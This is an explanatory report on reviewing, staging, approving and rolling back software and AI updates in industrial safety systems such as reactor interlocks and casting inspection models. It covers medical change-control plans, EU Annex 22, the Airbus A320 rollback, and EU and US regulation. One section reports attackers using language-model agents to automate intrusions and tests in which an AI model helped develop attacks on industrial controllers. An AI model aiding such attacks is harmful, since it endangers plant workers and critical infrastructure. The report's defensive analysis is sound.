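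In the published example, the engineer loads the program as soon as it compiles. That is acceptable for a program that handles coloured discs, but for an interlock, successful compilation is weak evidence that the program works, and one engineer's confirmation is only part of a sign-off. The plant would need to add validation and its usual approvals between the third and fourth levels, and the assistant should not have a password for the safety controller. Kersting and Benndorf have not yet published a quantitative evaluation, so there is no evidence about how often engineers confirm a bad program.

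*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for a particle detector at CERN that would at first only read data. Later it could offer a few "Quick Commands", such as resetting a particular group of circuit boards. Experts would approve each command and its permitted settings in advance. The control-room operator would preview and confirm the command, and separate software would block it if the equipment was in the wrong state. The system is only a proposal, but engineers can test a short list of commands far more thoroughly than an assistant that can write any program.

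### Approving a range of updates in advance

Plants can apply the same idea to updates. The best-developed model is the predetermined change control plan for medical devices, which US law has allowed since the end of 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan to the FDA with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how each will be made and tested, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

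Suppose a company sells software that checks brain scans for signs of stroke, and expects to retrain it for new scanners. Its plan could specify which scanners, how many new scans the company will test the software on, and the minimum share of strokes the software must detect. The company would not put a version into service if it failed the test. It would also need a new review for a version that checks for tumours, because the plan does not cover that use.

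Much of this would work for an interlock. A plan for the reactor might allow any trip point from 9.5 to 10 bar and require three tests in which pressure rises at the fastest assessed rate and the interlock trips within 0.1 bar of its setting. It would exclude trip points above 10 bar because the original assessment did not cover them. The engineers would do the difficult thinking once, with no updates waiting for approval, and later reviews would be shorter.

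A plan for an inspection model should compare every version with the one that the plant originally validated, separately for each type of defect. If each version may instead catch one percentage point fewer defects than the last, ten approved updates could lower the share of defects caught from 94 percent to 84 percent without breaking the rule.

Other parts of the medical scheme carry over less well. Stroke software may be used on thousands of patients a year, so the manufacturer can find out fairly soon whether an update has made it worse. The reactor's interlock is needed once in 100 years, so its service record will provide almost no evidence of whether an update has made it worse. The plan has to rely on tests in which someone creates or simulates the dangerous condition.

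For an interlock, the vendor could define the updates and supply general tests, but each operating company would have to add its own limits and site tests. The company would also have to make clear that approving the plan counts as the authorisation IEC 61511 requires for each modification.

A good plan can settle in advance what evidence is enough and how much risk the company will accept, but a person still has to permit the work and release the interlock into service each time.

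An AI system could in principle set the trip point within the approved range, but it would need write access to the safety controller. A fault in the software that enforces the range could then let it set any value. Half a bar of adjustment is not worth that risk, particularly when a technician can make the same change in a few minutes.

### The dispute over adaptive and generative models

The EU's draft Annex 22 on good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines excludes adaptive and generative models from critical uses. A model permitted for those uses must always give the same output for the same input. A manufacturer may use machine learning to build such a model, but the finished model must stop learning (Bioprocess Online, 2025). Generative models could still do less critical work if qualified people check the output.

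ISPE objects that the rule would restrict innovation. For the same reason, it also wants generative models, including language models, allowed in critical work after rigorous evaluation.

Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, adds that drug manufacturing already depends on people, who are highly variable. Companies train, test and monitor inspectors and make a named person responsible, but do not require two inspectors always to agree. Drapeau would approve a specific person to use a specific version of a system for a specific task, and reassess the approval whenever the person, version or task changes.

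He also gives some of the best reasons for the exclusion. A manufacturer that has never seen a language model's training data cannot prove that its test cases were absent from them. The model's explanation of an answer is more output and may not reflect how it reached the answer. A high probability for the next word does not mean that the statement is true. A vendor that hosts the model can change it without the manufacturer's knowledge. These problems make it hard to apply the draft's test rules to a language model, even if its developers remove the randomness.

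The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop on this question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. It asked experts how well guardrails (controls that detect or block bad output) work, and what evidence would justify relying on them. It also asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. In EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), speakers from industry associations introduce all six topics, although the agency also invited academics and other regulators. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on the second day.

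EMA expected the workshop to produce a report but has announced no decision on the exclusion. Drapeau thinks regulators would not have spent two days on guardrails if they had no intention of reconsidering it, though he acknowledges this is his own reading.

The case for excluding adaptive models is stronger than the case for excluding all generative ones. If the foundry's inspection model learns from each day's production, it keeps changing, while collecting the 299 cracked castings for a test takes about a month. By the time the model passes, it has changed again, so the result describes an earlier version. Better guardrails might catch some of the model's errors, but the test result would still be out of date.

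A generative model with fixed parameters stays the same long enough to test. If its answers vary, the foundry can show it each casting several times. A model that recognises a certain crack 90 percent of the time will usually pass a single test, but has only a 35 percent chance of being right in all of ten independent tries. Repeated tests can measure this variation, but they do not replace a large sample of different castings. If the version is fixed and has been tested on enough defects, a regulator could reasonably allow it to inspect products. There is little reason to use such a model for an interlock, because comparing a pressure with 10 bar takes one line of ordinary code.

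Drapeau's alternative relies heavily on the person who checks the output, and he concedes that automation bias makes checking harder. He would test reviewers on specific failures, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. Such a test is much more convincing than a training certificate. But if reviewers catch only half of the errors, as the developers did with faults in code, the other half will reach production with a named person's approval.

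## Urgent security updates, staged installation and rollback

The strongest objection to slow approval is that a security hole stays open until the impact analysis, tests and four approvals are complete. An attacker who learns of a flaw in the reactor's controller could change the interlock's trip point while the plant is still checking the patch.

### How fast attackers move and how slowly plants patch

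AI has made this objection stronger. CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) reports "numerous incidents" in which attackers used language-model agents to automate parts of a break-in. Some of the victims ran critical infrastructure. CISA says the agents rely on familiar tactics and weaknesses, but work faster and reach more targets. *AI Attacks on OT*, a review of the evidence by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, cites a Microsoft report on a group that used such a tool to attempt 2,900 sign-ins a minute. In several cases the group had privileged access to cloud systems within three hours of first contact.

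Those were cloud accounts, which are easier to reach than most controllers. But in August 2026, CISA and four other US agencies warned that attackers were preparing AI-generated scripts to use against Siemens S7 controllers and searching the internet for ones with outdated software. According to *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks* (Paganini, 2026), the warning includes Siemens' safety controllers, so interlocks are among the possible targets. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports on tests in which Anthropic's Claude helped develop attacks on the kind of controllers that water utilities use.

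Reliable figures for how quickly attackers exploit industrial flaws are scarce. POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026) reports a claim by Siemens Energy, a vendor, that AI can exploit a flaw in 15 minutes while utilities take months to recover. Even if both figures are right, they do not measure how late plants install patches, because recovering from an attack is a different task.

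In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and allowed them to defer the rest. CyberScoop reports that agencies must fix a flaw within three days if it meets all four of the order's risk criteria, and that the order is partly a response to AI. The order does not bind private plants, and few could comply. In *How Likely Is That To Kill Anyone?*, Ginter writes that a typical refinery shuts down completely once every three years. Some plants, by Ginter's account, test a patch for months, and others wait for the next shutdown, which could be three years away.

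The number of patches adds to the delay. Kovacs (2026), in *ICS Patch Tuesday*, counted 17 security advisories from Siemens alone in October's round. If each led to a 20-hour review, that month would use 340 of the 400 hours that the plant in the earlier review-load example could spare in a year. Most advisories will concern equipment that a given plant doesn't own, but the plant needs an accurate inventory to tell which.

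### Why engineers hesitate

Ginter describes a refinery that shuts down every three years. Staff restart it at 5 percent of capacity and walk around looking and listening for trouble, then raise it to 25, 50 and finally 100 percent. The whole restart takes about three weeks. The following Tuesday, Microsoft releases a Windows update. The engineers do not have its source code and could not analyse it if they did. Repeating the restart for every monthly update would be impractical, but they have no other way to be as confident in the updated system.

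Some equipment also has a safety certificate that covers only the software version the vendor submitted. Ginter says certification can cost up to half a million dollars, and that a plant cannot use the equipment with a security update until the vendor has recertified it. He writes for his employer, Waterfall, which sells hardware for isolating plant networks and benefits when plants decide they cannot patch. Still, the CrowdStrike crash showed that the engineering problem is real.

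A rough calculation shows when testing is worth the wait. Suppose an untested patch has a 1 percent chance of defeating both the reactor's alarm and its interlock, and a month of testing would catch 80 percent of such faults. With both layers gone, the chance of an accident before the annual test is about 5 percent, leaving out the relief valve. The probability that testing prevents an accident is therefore:

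0.01 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.0004

The plant has to compare that chance, one in 2,500, with the chance that an intruder exploits the flaw during the month of testing. A bad patch does harm only when ordinary control fails, but an intruder can disable the interlock and raise the pressure on the same day. If every successful intrusion caused an accident, the month of testing would be worthwhile only when the chance of an intrusion was below one in 2,500. That may well be true of a controller that nobody outside the plant can reach, but it is hard to believe of one with an internet connection and a published flaw.

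### Isolate first, then test

The main guidance on industrial patching is IEC 62443-2-3, a technical report that the US standards body ISA publishes as TR62443-2-3. Under this guidance, vendors should tell customers which patches are compatible with their products, and the companies that own the systems test and authorise patches for their own sites. PERA's training slides, *Software Upgrades and Patches for Plant ICS, OT, and IT Systems*, list the report as a reference and tell plants to use a risk analysis to decide whether to install a patch immediately, at the next shutdown or not at all. PERA considers it "rarely advisable" to patch control systems, including alarms and interlocks, before the next shutdown.

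That advice is safe only if attackers cannot reach the system in the meantime. The middle course is to isolate the system, add temporary protection, test the patch and then install it. At the reactor, engineers would first disconnect the vendor's remote link and block the route from the office network. They would turn the controller's key to the run position, allow only one engineering computer to connect, and watch that connection for unexpected commands. The plant could then spend a month testing the patch at much lower risk.

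CISA's November alert likewise tells organisations that cannot patch immediately to consider removing the equipment or adding compensating controls. Ampyx Cyber argues that this year's industrial incidents had more to do with devices attackers could reach than with missing patches. It cites a count by the company Censys, which found 134,000 industrial control hosts exposed to the internet. Patching an exposed controller removes one flaw, but taking it off the internet also protects it from remote attacks on flaws nobody has found yet.

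Isolating a system is a change and needs a short impact analysis, because the link that an attacker might use may also carry alarm messages, or images sent to an inspection model on the vendor's servers. Isolation also does not stop an infected laptop that a technician carries into the plant. The record should give a date by which the plant will either install the patch or review the isolation again.

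Ginter makes an exception for remote-access systems, which he thinks plants should patch as aggressively as offices do. They are among the systems most exposed to attack, and most sites can run safely without them. If a system is both highly exposed and essential to safety, he says, the design is bad and urgently needs to change.

### A staged installation

A staged installation limits how much of the plant a bad update can affect before someone notices. Suppose that the site has twelve controllers of the same type, including the reactor's, and the vendor releases new firmware:

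1. Engineers list all twelve, with their firmware, settings and connections, and save a complete backup of each. They restore one backup on a spare controller to check that it works.
2. They install the update on the spare controller and run the tests described earlier, including the slow pressure rise that exposes a longer filter.
3. They update one controller whose failure would endanger nobody, such as the one that runs a cooling-water pump with a standby.
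4. They wait, for example for 30 days, and watch for crashes, slow responses and unexpected alarms.
5. They export every alarm limit, filter, deadband, suppression rule and trip point from the updated controller and compare the list with the one from before the update.
6. They update the other controllers in small groups and repeat the comparison each time. The reactor's comes last, during a shutdown, with its own site test and release into service.

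Ginter describes a similar order, in which staff update the least vital equipment first and then the backups for vital equipment. They then switch over to the updated backups and can switch back to the unpatched primaries if anything goes wrong. This works only if the two machines are really separate. At Olympic, the backup computer had automatically copied the suspect records, so engineers should turn off such copying until the trial is over.

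How long to wait depends on how often the fault occurs. If the new firmware makes a controller freeze once in 100 days on average, a single controller has only a 26 percent chance of freezing within 30 days. With ten controllers in the trial, the chance of at least one freeze in that time is 95 percent. A plant with one spare pump therefore learns little from waiting a month, and would do better to ask the vendor how many other customers have run the update, for how long, and what faults they found.

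The reactor needs its interlock so rarely that no reasonable wait would reveal a trip point of 20 bar. Comparing the settings would reveal it in minutes, but could miss a filter written into the firmware, which may not appear in any list of settings. Only the test with rising pressure would find such a filter.

### Emergency approval

An emergency approval allows an update into service before the plant has collected the usual evidence, because waiting would be more dangerous. It should require that attackers are using the flaw or soon will be, that they could reach this controller, and that the plant cannot isolate it or shut it down safely. A vendor's "critical" label doesn't establish any of these conditions for a particular plant. If the label alone is enough, most security updates will eventually go through the emergency route instead of ordinary review.

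For an urgent security update, the same people make the four decisions, but with less evidence. The backup, the comparison of settings, and one test each of the alarm and interlock should stay, because they take only hours and catch the worst faults. The plant can postpone the month-long trial and the full set of regression tests. The site manager signs by name to accept the risk of postponing the tests, and the approval expires after perhaps 14 days.

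During those 14 days, someone who did not take part in the emergency decision completes the missing tests and the impact analysis. This reviewer also checks whether the emergency was genuine, and must be able to have the update removed. Two weeks without visible trouble is almost no evidence that an updated interlock works, though reviewers will be tempted to approve the update because of it. If nobody finishes the review in time, the plant has to stop the unit until the review is complete, because letting the approval lapse would bring back the old version, which still has the vulnerability.

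### How Airbus went back a version

The best-documented recent rollback of safety software comes from aviation. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 22 people had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial copy of the investigators' records. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators, says that the autopilot corrected the dive after four or five seconds. The dive probably happened as control switched from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to another; these computers move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

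Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), sent to airlines on 28 November, traced a vulnerability to one combination of hardware and software. The software was version L104, which Airbus had introduced under the label "supporting safety beyond standard". Solar flares could disturb a computer running L104, and in the worst case the elevators might move far enough to overload the airframe. Earlier versions did not have the problem, so Airbus told airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight.

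The procedure took three hours of labour. Mechanics identified the version on both computers, loaded L103+ on the first, and checked its part number before starting on the second. If the aircraft or its computers could not accept new software this way, mechanics replaced both computers. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed modification (Airbus, 2025).

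Rolling back the software meant changing documents too. The parts catalogue restricted which computers could replace which, so Airbus told airlines to disregard those restrictions until it had amended the catalogue. It also had to revise flight documents to match the older software. Similarly, a plant that returns to an earlier alarm system has to withdraw any procedures and training that describe the new one.

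The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both issued emergency orders on 28 November, before consulting the public. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 US aircraft needed the change, and explains that the danger justified skipping the usual public comments. The FAA invited comments afterwards, until 19 February. EASA consulted in April 2026 on a new version of its own order. The resulting *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) kept the ban on L104 but clarified which computers it covered, allowed other replacements, and set a deadline for amending flight manuals. A follow-up review can improve an emergency decision even when the decision was right.

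Airbus could go back one version, from L104 to L103+, but no further on its newer models. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2022-0028* (2022) had already banned versions L98 to L103 on the A320neo family, because false airspeed readings could make the aircraft unstable after take-off. L103+ fixed this problem, but if it had shared L104's weakness, airlines would have had no acceptable older software to load on those aircraft.

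They also did not need to know exactly what was wrong with L104, only that the older version did not have the vulnerability. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) noted in May 2026 that the investigation was still open. Daniels, an engineer who has developed aircraft software, suspects that L104 added a function that the other computers did not cross-check, but calls this a guess.

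This would be harder for a plant. Airbus knew which aircraft might have L104 and kept the older version ready to load, and regulators could ground any aircraft that still needed the change. A parked aircraft is also in a safe state, while a reactor may need hours to reach one, and shutting it down has its own hazards. A plant might therefore have to make the change before the next startup, instead of on a deadline like "before the next flight".

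### What can prevent a rollback

A plant has to prepare for a rollback before it installs the update. PERA recommends keeping a certified "golden copy" of all installed software, but the software alone may not be enough:

| Obstacle | Example | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing settings | The vendor can supply the old firmware, but nobody saved the reactor's alarm limits | Save firmware, program and settings together, and practise restoring them |
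| New data format | The update converts the alarm database, and the old software cannot read the result | Keep an unconverted copy and a list of every later change |
| Retrained model | The foundry has the old model, but has since replaced the program that crops its images | Save the model with its rejection score, image software and test castings |
| Withdrawn hosted version | The vendor has switched off the old model | Agree on a period when both versions run, and have another way to inspect |
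| Known security flaw | The old firmware has the hole that the update closed | Isolate the controller before going back |

If an update changes the data format, rolling it back takes more work as time passes. Suppose engineers approve 40 alarm changes in the two months after such an update and then have to roll it back. The database saved before the update has none of these changes, so the engineers need to re-enter and retest them before the reactor restarts.

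A hosted model is the hardest to roll back because the vendor controls the old version. If the vendor withdraws that version after 90 days' notice, the foundry cannot return to it when it finds on day 91 that the new model misses cold shuts. The vendor should keep both versions available for at least as long as the foundry needs to test the new one on the rarest important defects. If the vendor will not agree, the foundry has to treat the update as irreversible and ask for much stronger evidence beforehand.

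If a security update proves faulty, the plant may have to choose between running it and returning to a version with a known security flaw. Some devices block older firmware so that attackers cannot reinstall a vulnerable version. Plants should test for this block on the spare controller before updating the one on the reactor. If the old version still loads, the plant can run it behind the temporary protection described above until the vendor fixes the new one. An approved version can also lose its approval later, as L98 to L103 did, so the plant should check its golden copy against new security advisories.

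### Monitoring after an update

Some faults appear only in service, so the plant must decide beforehand what it will measure and which results will trigger a return to the old version or to control without AI. False alarms are an obvious measure for a model that watches for abnormal conditions. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors that learn what normal operation looks like and flag departures from it. For each detector, they set a limit that only 1 percent of normal readings exceeded in the training data. In later data from a water-treatment test plant, between 78 and 80 percent of normal readings exceeded that limit for four of the detectors.

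Updating the model's picture of normal operation can make detection worse. Shi and colleagues tried it on 15 combinations of detector and dataset, and it helped in only four. The fifth detector at the water plant was still working well before the update, with only 1.3 percent of normal readings over the limit. Afterward, the chance that it scored a moment of attack higher than a normal moment fell from 89 percent to 52 percent, barely better than guessing. Such updates can lead the model to treat an attack or a fault as normal. If false alarms jump, the plant should therefore return to its conventional alarms while engineers investigate, rather than retrain the model automatically.

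The next table gives possible triggers for an AI system that adjusts the reactor's feed and for the foundry's inspection model. The numbers are illustrative, and each plant would have to work out its own.

| Measurement | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Installed version and settings | Any difference from the approved record | Switch off the AI, restore the approved version and find out who changed it |
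| Reactor pressure | 6 bar, or two sensors disagree | Conventional control takes over automatically |
| Time the AI takes to answer | One missed deadline | Conventional control takes over automatically |
| Dangerous pressure rises | Two in a year | Conventional control until engineers have reviewed the AI |
| Score of a known cracked casting | Falls from 0.85 to 0.82, where 0.80 is the limit for rejection | Hold new castings and inspect them without the model |

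Two pressure rises in a year would be strong evidence against the AI. Under ordinary control they occur once in ten years on average, so the chance of two or more in a given year is about 0.5 percent. A single rise has a chance of nearly 10 percent and might be bad luck, though it still deserves an investigation. The foundry can get an earlier warning by running the same cracked casting past the camera every morning. A falling score reveals new lamps or a dirty lens before the model starts to accept such cracks.

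Plants have to be ready to run without AI whenever a rollback trigger is met. The A320 probably pitched down during a switch between computers, so plants should test the handover as well as the controller that takes over. They also need enough people to take over the model's work. If a person needs 30 seconds to inspect a casting, inspecting 10,000 castings a day takes about 83 hours, or more than ten inspectors on eight-hour shifts. A foundry that has let its inspectors go will have to stop shipping castings until the model works again, and the manager should know that when setting the trigger threshold.

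## Who is responsible: vendor, operating company and regulator

Broadly, the vendor is responsible for the product it sells, the operating company is responsible for running the plant safely, and public authorities check both. Rolling back an update may require something only the vendor has, such as the previous version of a hosted model. The law and the contract determine whether the vendor must supply it.

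The firmware update that restored factory settings and switched off the reactor's pressure alarm involves the vendor, the operating company and the regulator. The vendor released software that erased its customer's settings. The operating company ran the reactor without checking that the alarm still sounded. An inspector from the regulator might ask why the company had no procedure that would have caught the update. The vendor's mistake does not excuse the operating company, because only the company could have kept the reactor shut down.

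An injured worker may also have a claim against the vendor. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and keeps a manufacturer liable for defects caused by its own later updates. It does not cover damage to property used only for business, so the operating company would usually have to recover the cost of a wrecked reactor under its contract.

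### Safety software under the EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers machines with a drive and at least one moving part, such as presses and the robot that moves castings around the foundry, and the components that make them safe. Where a more specific EU law covers a risk, that law applies instead. Pressure equipment has its own directive, so the regulation probably won't cover most of the reactor's pressure interlock.

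The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that machines placed on the EU market before that date must comply with the old directive. Most machines in use in 2027 will therefore not have been designed to the new rules.

Under the regulation, software can be a safety component in its own right. Suppose a company sells a program that stops the foundry's robot when someone comes near. The program is a safety component because the robot could hit a person if the program fails, but can work without it. The company must therefore assess the risks, compile technical documentation, declare that the program meets the regulation and apply the CE marking. If the robot's manufacturer builds in the same function, the software is not sold separately, so the manufacturer assesses it as part of the robot.

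For most products, nobody outside the manufacturer has to check its work. For some listed categories, including devices that detect people and logic units for safety functions, the manufacturer may assess its own product only if it fully applies official standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, a notified body, an independent testing organisation designated by a national government, must assess it. Safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning always need assessment by a notified body. The *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of the Machinery Expert Group, which advises the European Commission, confirm this division.

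If a learning system is built into a machine, the notified body assesses only that system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). For example, if a robot uses a model to detect people, the robot's manufacturer may be the only one to check that the brakes act quickly enough after the model detects someone.

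The regulation does not define "self-evolving". An adaptive model that keeps learning on the factory floor clearly qualifies, but a static model arguably does not, even if the vendor replaces it every three months, because it never changes itself. On a broader reading, any behaviour that a model acquires through training is self-evolving, so static models would also need a notified body. The Commission's guide to the regulation may settle this, though it will not be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a status page from a seller of compliance software, reports that the drafts on AI safety functions had not been fully approved by October 2026.

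Under the regulation, the manufacturer sets the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its users may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to danger, even while the machine is learning. A robot could be allowed to learn a faster route between two conveyors, but not to reduce the distance at which it stops for people.

### What the version log is for

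Under the regulation, a machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and make that information easily accessible at all times, so a technician could compare the installed version with the sign-off record in a minute. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, legitimate or not, a kind of evidence that investigators of the Olympic pipeline accident lacked.

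A separate log must record each version of the safety software uploaded after the machine was sold, and each record must be kept for five years after the upload. Self-evolving systems must also record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for one year. Both requirements exist "exclusively" so that manufacturers can prove conformity when a national authority asks. The operating company gets no right to see the records, so if it wants them for its own investigations, it has to ask for them in the contract.

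A log also doesn't stop an update. If version 5.4.2 installs itself at night and makes the robot slower to stop, the log will record the new version number but not the slower stop. Another requirement may be more useful to the plant, because it helps users check whether the robot still stops in time. Where applicable, manufacturers must design machines so that users can test the safety functions, and must supply any special equipment needed and, where appropriate, the test procedures.

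### Planned updates and "substantial modification"

Anyone who carries out a substantial modification in the course of business takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part of the machine affected. The European Union defines the term by conditions that must all hold:

- Someone changes the machine, physically or digitally, after it has been sold or put into service.
- The change is "not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer".
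- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The machine then needs either extra guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

An update that the manufacturer planned is therefore not a substantial modification, even if it makes the machine more dangerous. The definition does not specify when the manufacturer must have planned it. Suppose the manufacturer sells the robot in 2027 and in 2030 sends out a new detection model that nobody had thought of at the time of sale. The manufacturer planned the update before sending it. If that is enough, no update from a manufacturer to its own machine can be a substantial modification, but if the plan has to date from the original sale, this one might be. A working group for the Commission's guide is studying the term, but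 none of the four chapters published by November 2026 covers it.

If the program that stops the robot comes from a different company, the robot's manufacturer may not know about an update that company has planned. The update could then be a substantial modification of the robot, provided the other conditions hold. The regulation holds whoever "carries out" the modification responsible, but it does not specify who that is when a vendor sends a file and a plant engineer clicks "install". If the file installs itself, the vendor seems more likely to be responsible.

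The manufacturer's original risk assessment must cover the machine's whole life, which is defined to include digital modifications the manufacturer foresees. For a self-evolving system, it must also cover hazards from the intended evolution that are foreseeable when the machine is sold. If the manufacturer later has reason to believe that a machine it sold does not comply, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the machine, and tell the authorities if there is a risk to people.

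If a notified body has examined and certified the design, the manufacturer must report any modification that may affect compliance and get the body's approval. This is the closest the regulation comes to requiring outside sign-off for updates. However, the rule is written for the certified design, and it is less clear how it applies to an update sent only to machines already in use. The notified body also does not know how close the foundry's staff work to the robot.

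Different laws cover the plant's own review. The EU's directive on work equipment requires a special inspection after events that could make equipment unsafe, such as modification work. Sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances must also have procedures for planning modifications. These duties fall on the employer or the company that runs the site, whether or not the manufacturer planned the update.

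The definition of substantial modification became narrower while the regulation was being drafted. The 2021 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*, covered any unforeseen modification that affected compliance with the safety requirements. Suppose a plant engineer lengthens a filter on the robot's person detector by 0.4 seconds to prevent needless stops. If the robot's arm moves at 1.5 metres a second, it travels an extra 60 centimetres before it begins to stop. The manufacturer did not plan this change, and it could kill someone. The final definition may not cover it, because the remedy is to restore the filter, not to add a guard, so a plant that reviewed only substantial modifications could miss it.

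The Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024), which covers products with digital elements, uses the term "substantial modification" differently. Under that act, a vendor's own feature update can be a substantial modification, whether the vendor sends it separately or with a security fix. From December 2027, when most of the act's duties begin to apply, an update could be a substantial modification for cybersecurity but not for machine safety.

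### How the Digital Omnibus changed the AI Act for machinery

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on "high-risk" AI. It would originally have applied to AI safety components in machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a different list in the act. For products on that list, only a few provisions apply directly, including the one that determines what counts as high-risk. The European Union also postponed the high-risk rules for other products and uses. The current dates are:

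| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's main high-risk rules apply to listed uses, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules apply to AI in other regulated products, and the Commission's new requirements for AI in machinery must apply by then |

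The Commission has to write those new requirements and add them to the Machinery Regulation. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, as well as quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Parliament and the Council of member states then have two months to object, which they can extend by another two. To be sure of meeting the August deadline, the Commission needs to finish by early April 2028. Manufacturers will need the text well before that to design machines that comply.

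Industry argues that, without the move, two laws would have covered the same component, requiring two sets of paperwork and possibly two assessments. The Omnibus also gives possible overlap as a reason for the change. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, concludes that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Avoiding duplication is a reasonable aim, because duplicate paperwork does not make a robot safer.

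Trade unions objected that the move would weaken protection for workers, and the legal text supports part of this objection. The AI Act also requires companies that use high-risk AI to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. The Commission does not have to carry over these duties. Older EU law limits the loss because it already requires employers to consult workers about the safety consequences of new technology, but it does not specifically require a competent person with authority to oversee the AI.

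Workers have not lost any protection yet, since the AI Act's rules for AI in products would not have applied before August 2028. If the Commission misses its deadline, machinery will lack the AI-specific requirements that apply to other products, but the existing rules on safety functions, logs and outside assessment will still cover it.

The AI Act treats a safety component in a product as high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment by a notified body. If static models do not count as "self-evolving" and can therefore avoid that assessment, they may also avoid the requirements the Commission is about to write. A vendor could then release a new static model every month with no outside check, although the plant would face the same risk of a missed person or a lost alarm each time.

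The Omnibus also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. AI used solely for the non-safety aspects of quality control no longer qualifies, but any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still does. The foundry's inspection model may or may not qualify, depending on whether the castings become garden benches or relief valves. Even with relief valves, the act may not apply, because the model is not a component of the valve. The foundry would then have to rely on its own procedures and its contract with the vendor.

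### Employers in the United States

The US process safety rule makes the employer responsible for managing changes. A vendor whose technicians work on or next to a covered process is a contractor with some duties of its own, but a vendor that sends firmware remotely hardly fits that description. The employer may be able to recover money from the vendor, but it cannot transfer the duty to review the change.

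For most updates at a chemical plant, the employer both conducts the review and decides whether it was good enough. OSHA does not approve changes in advance, but it may inspect the records later, often after an accident.

### The nuclear exception

US nuclear plants follow a rule that defines when a change needs the regulator's approval beforehand. The rule, 10 CFR 50.59, starts from the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and how it would withstand accidents. In its long-standing form, the rule requires prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission if a change to the plant as described there would alter the technical specifications in its licence, or would do any of the following:

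- more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident the report has analysed
- more than minimally increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions
- more than minimally increase the consequences of such an accident
- more than minimally increase the consequences of such a malfunction
- create the possibility of a new type of accident
- create the possibility of a malfunction with a result the report has not considered
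- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
- depart from the report's methods of analysis

The sixth test is especially relevant to software. Suppose a plant replaces two separate electronic channels, each of which detects high pressure, with controllers that run the same program. Each controller may be more reliable than the old channel, but one programming error could now disable both. If the safety analysis report doesn't cover losing both together, the plant would need approval before making the change.

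The operating company applies these tests itself, so most changes still go ahead without the regulator's approval. But when it concludes that a change passes all the tests, it must write down why, keep the record until the licence ends, and send the regulator a summary at least every two years.

Even this rule might not have caught the update at the Hatch nuclear plant. The tests apply to changes to the plant as the safety analysis report describes it, and an engineer would probably not expect that report to cover a computer on the business network.

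Regulators could not easily extend the rule to chemical plants, because most have no operating licence based on this kind of safety report. An operating company can still borrow the approach. It could send an update to the site manager if the impact analysis finds that the update might make a dangerous event more frequent, make a safeguard more likely to fail, or cause two safeguards to fail together. An engineer who finds none of these risks would write down the reasons.

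### What to put in the contract

Contracts can fill some of the gaps that the law leaves. The guidance that CISA and its partners issued in December 2025 recommends that companies ask vendors of industrial equipment for several things. Five of them bear on updates:

| Term | What it gives the operating company | Does it reveal a new model? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI features | Knowledge that the product contains AI | Only if the vendor repeats the disclosure with each release |
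| A list of software components | A way to check the product against known security flaws | Only if the list includes the model's version and the vendor keeps it up to date |
| Notice of unsafe behaviour | A warning once the vendor knows of a danger | No |
| Operation without a vendor connection | Protection against updates that install themselves over that connection | No, and a technician can still bring one on a laptop |
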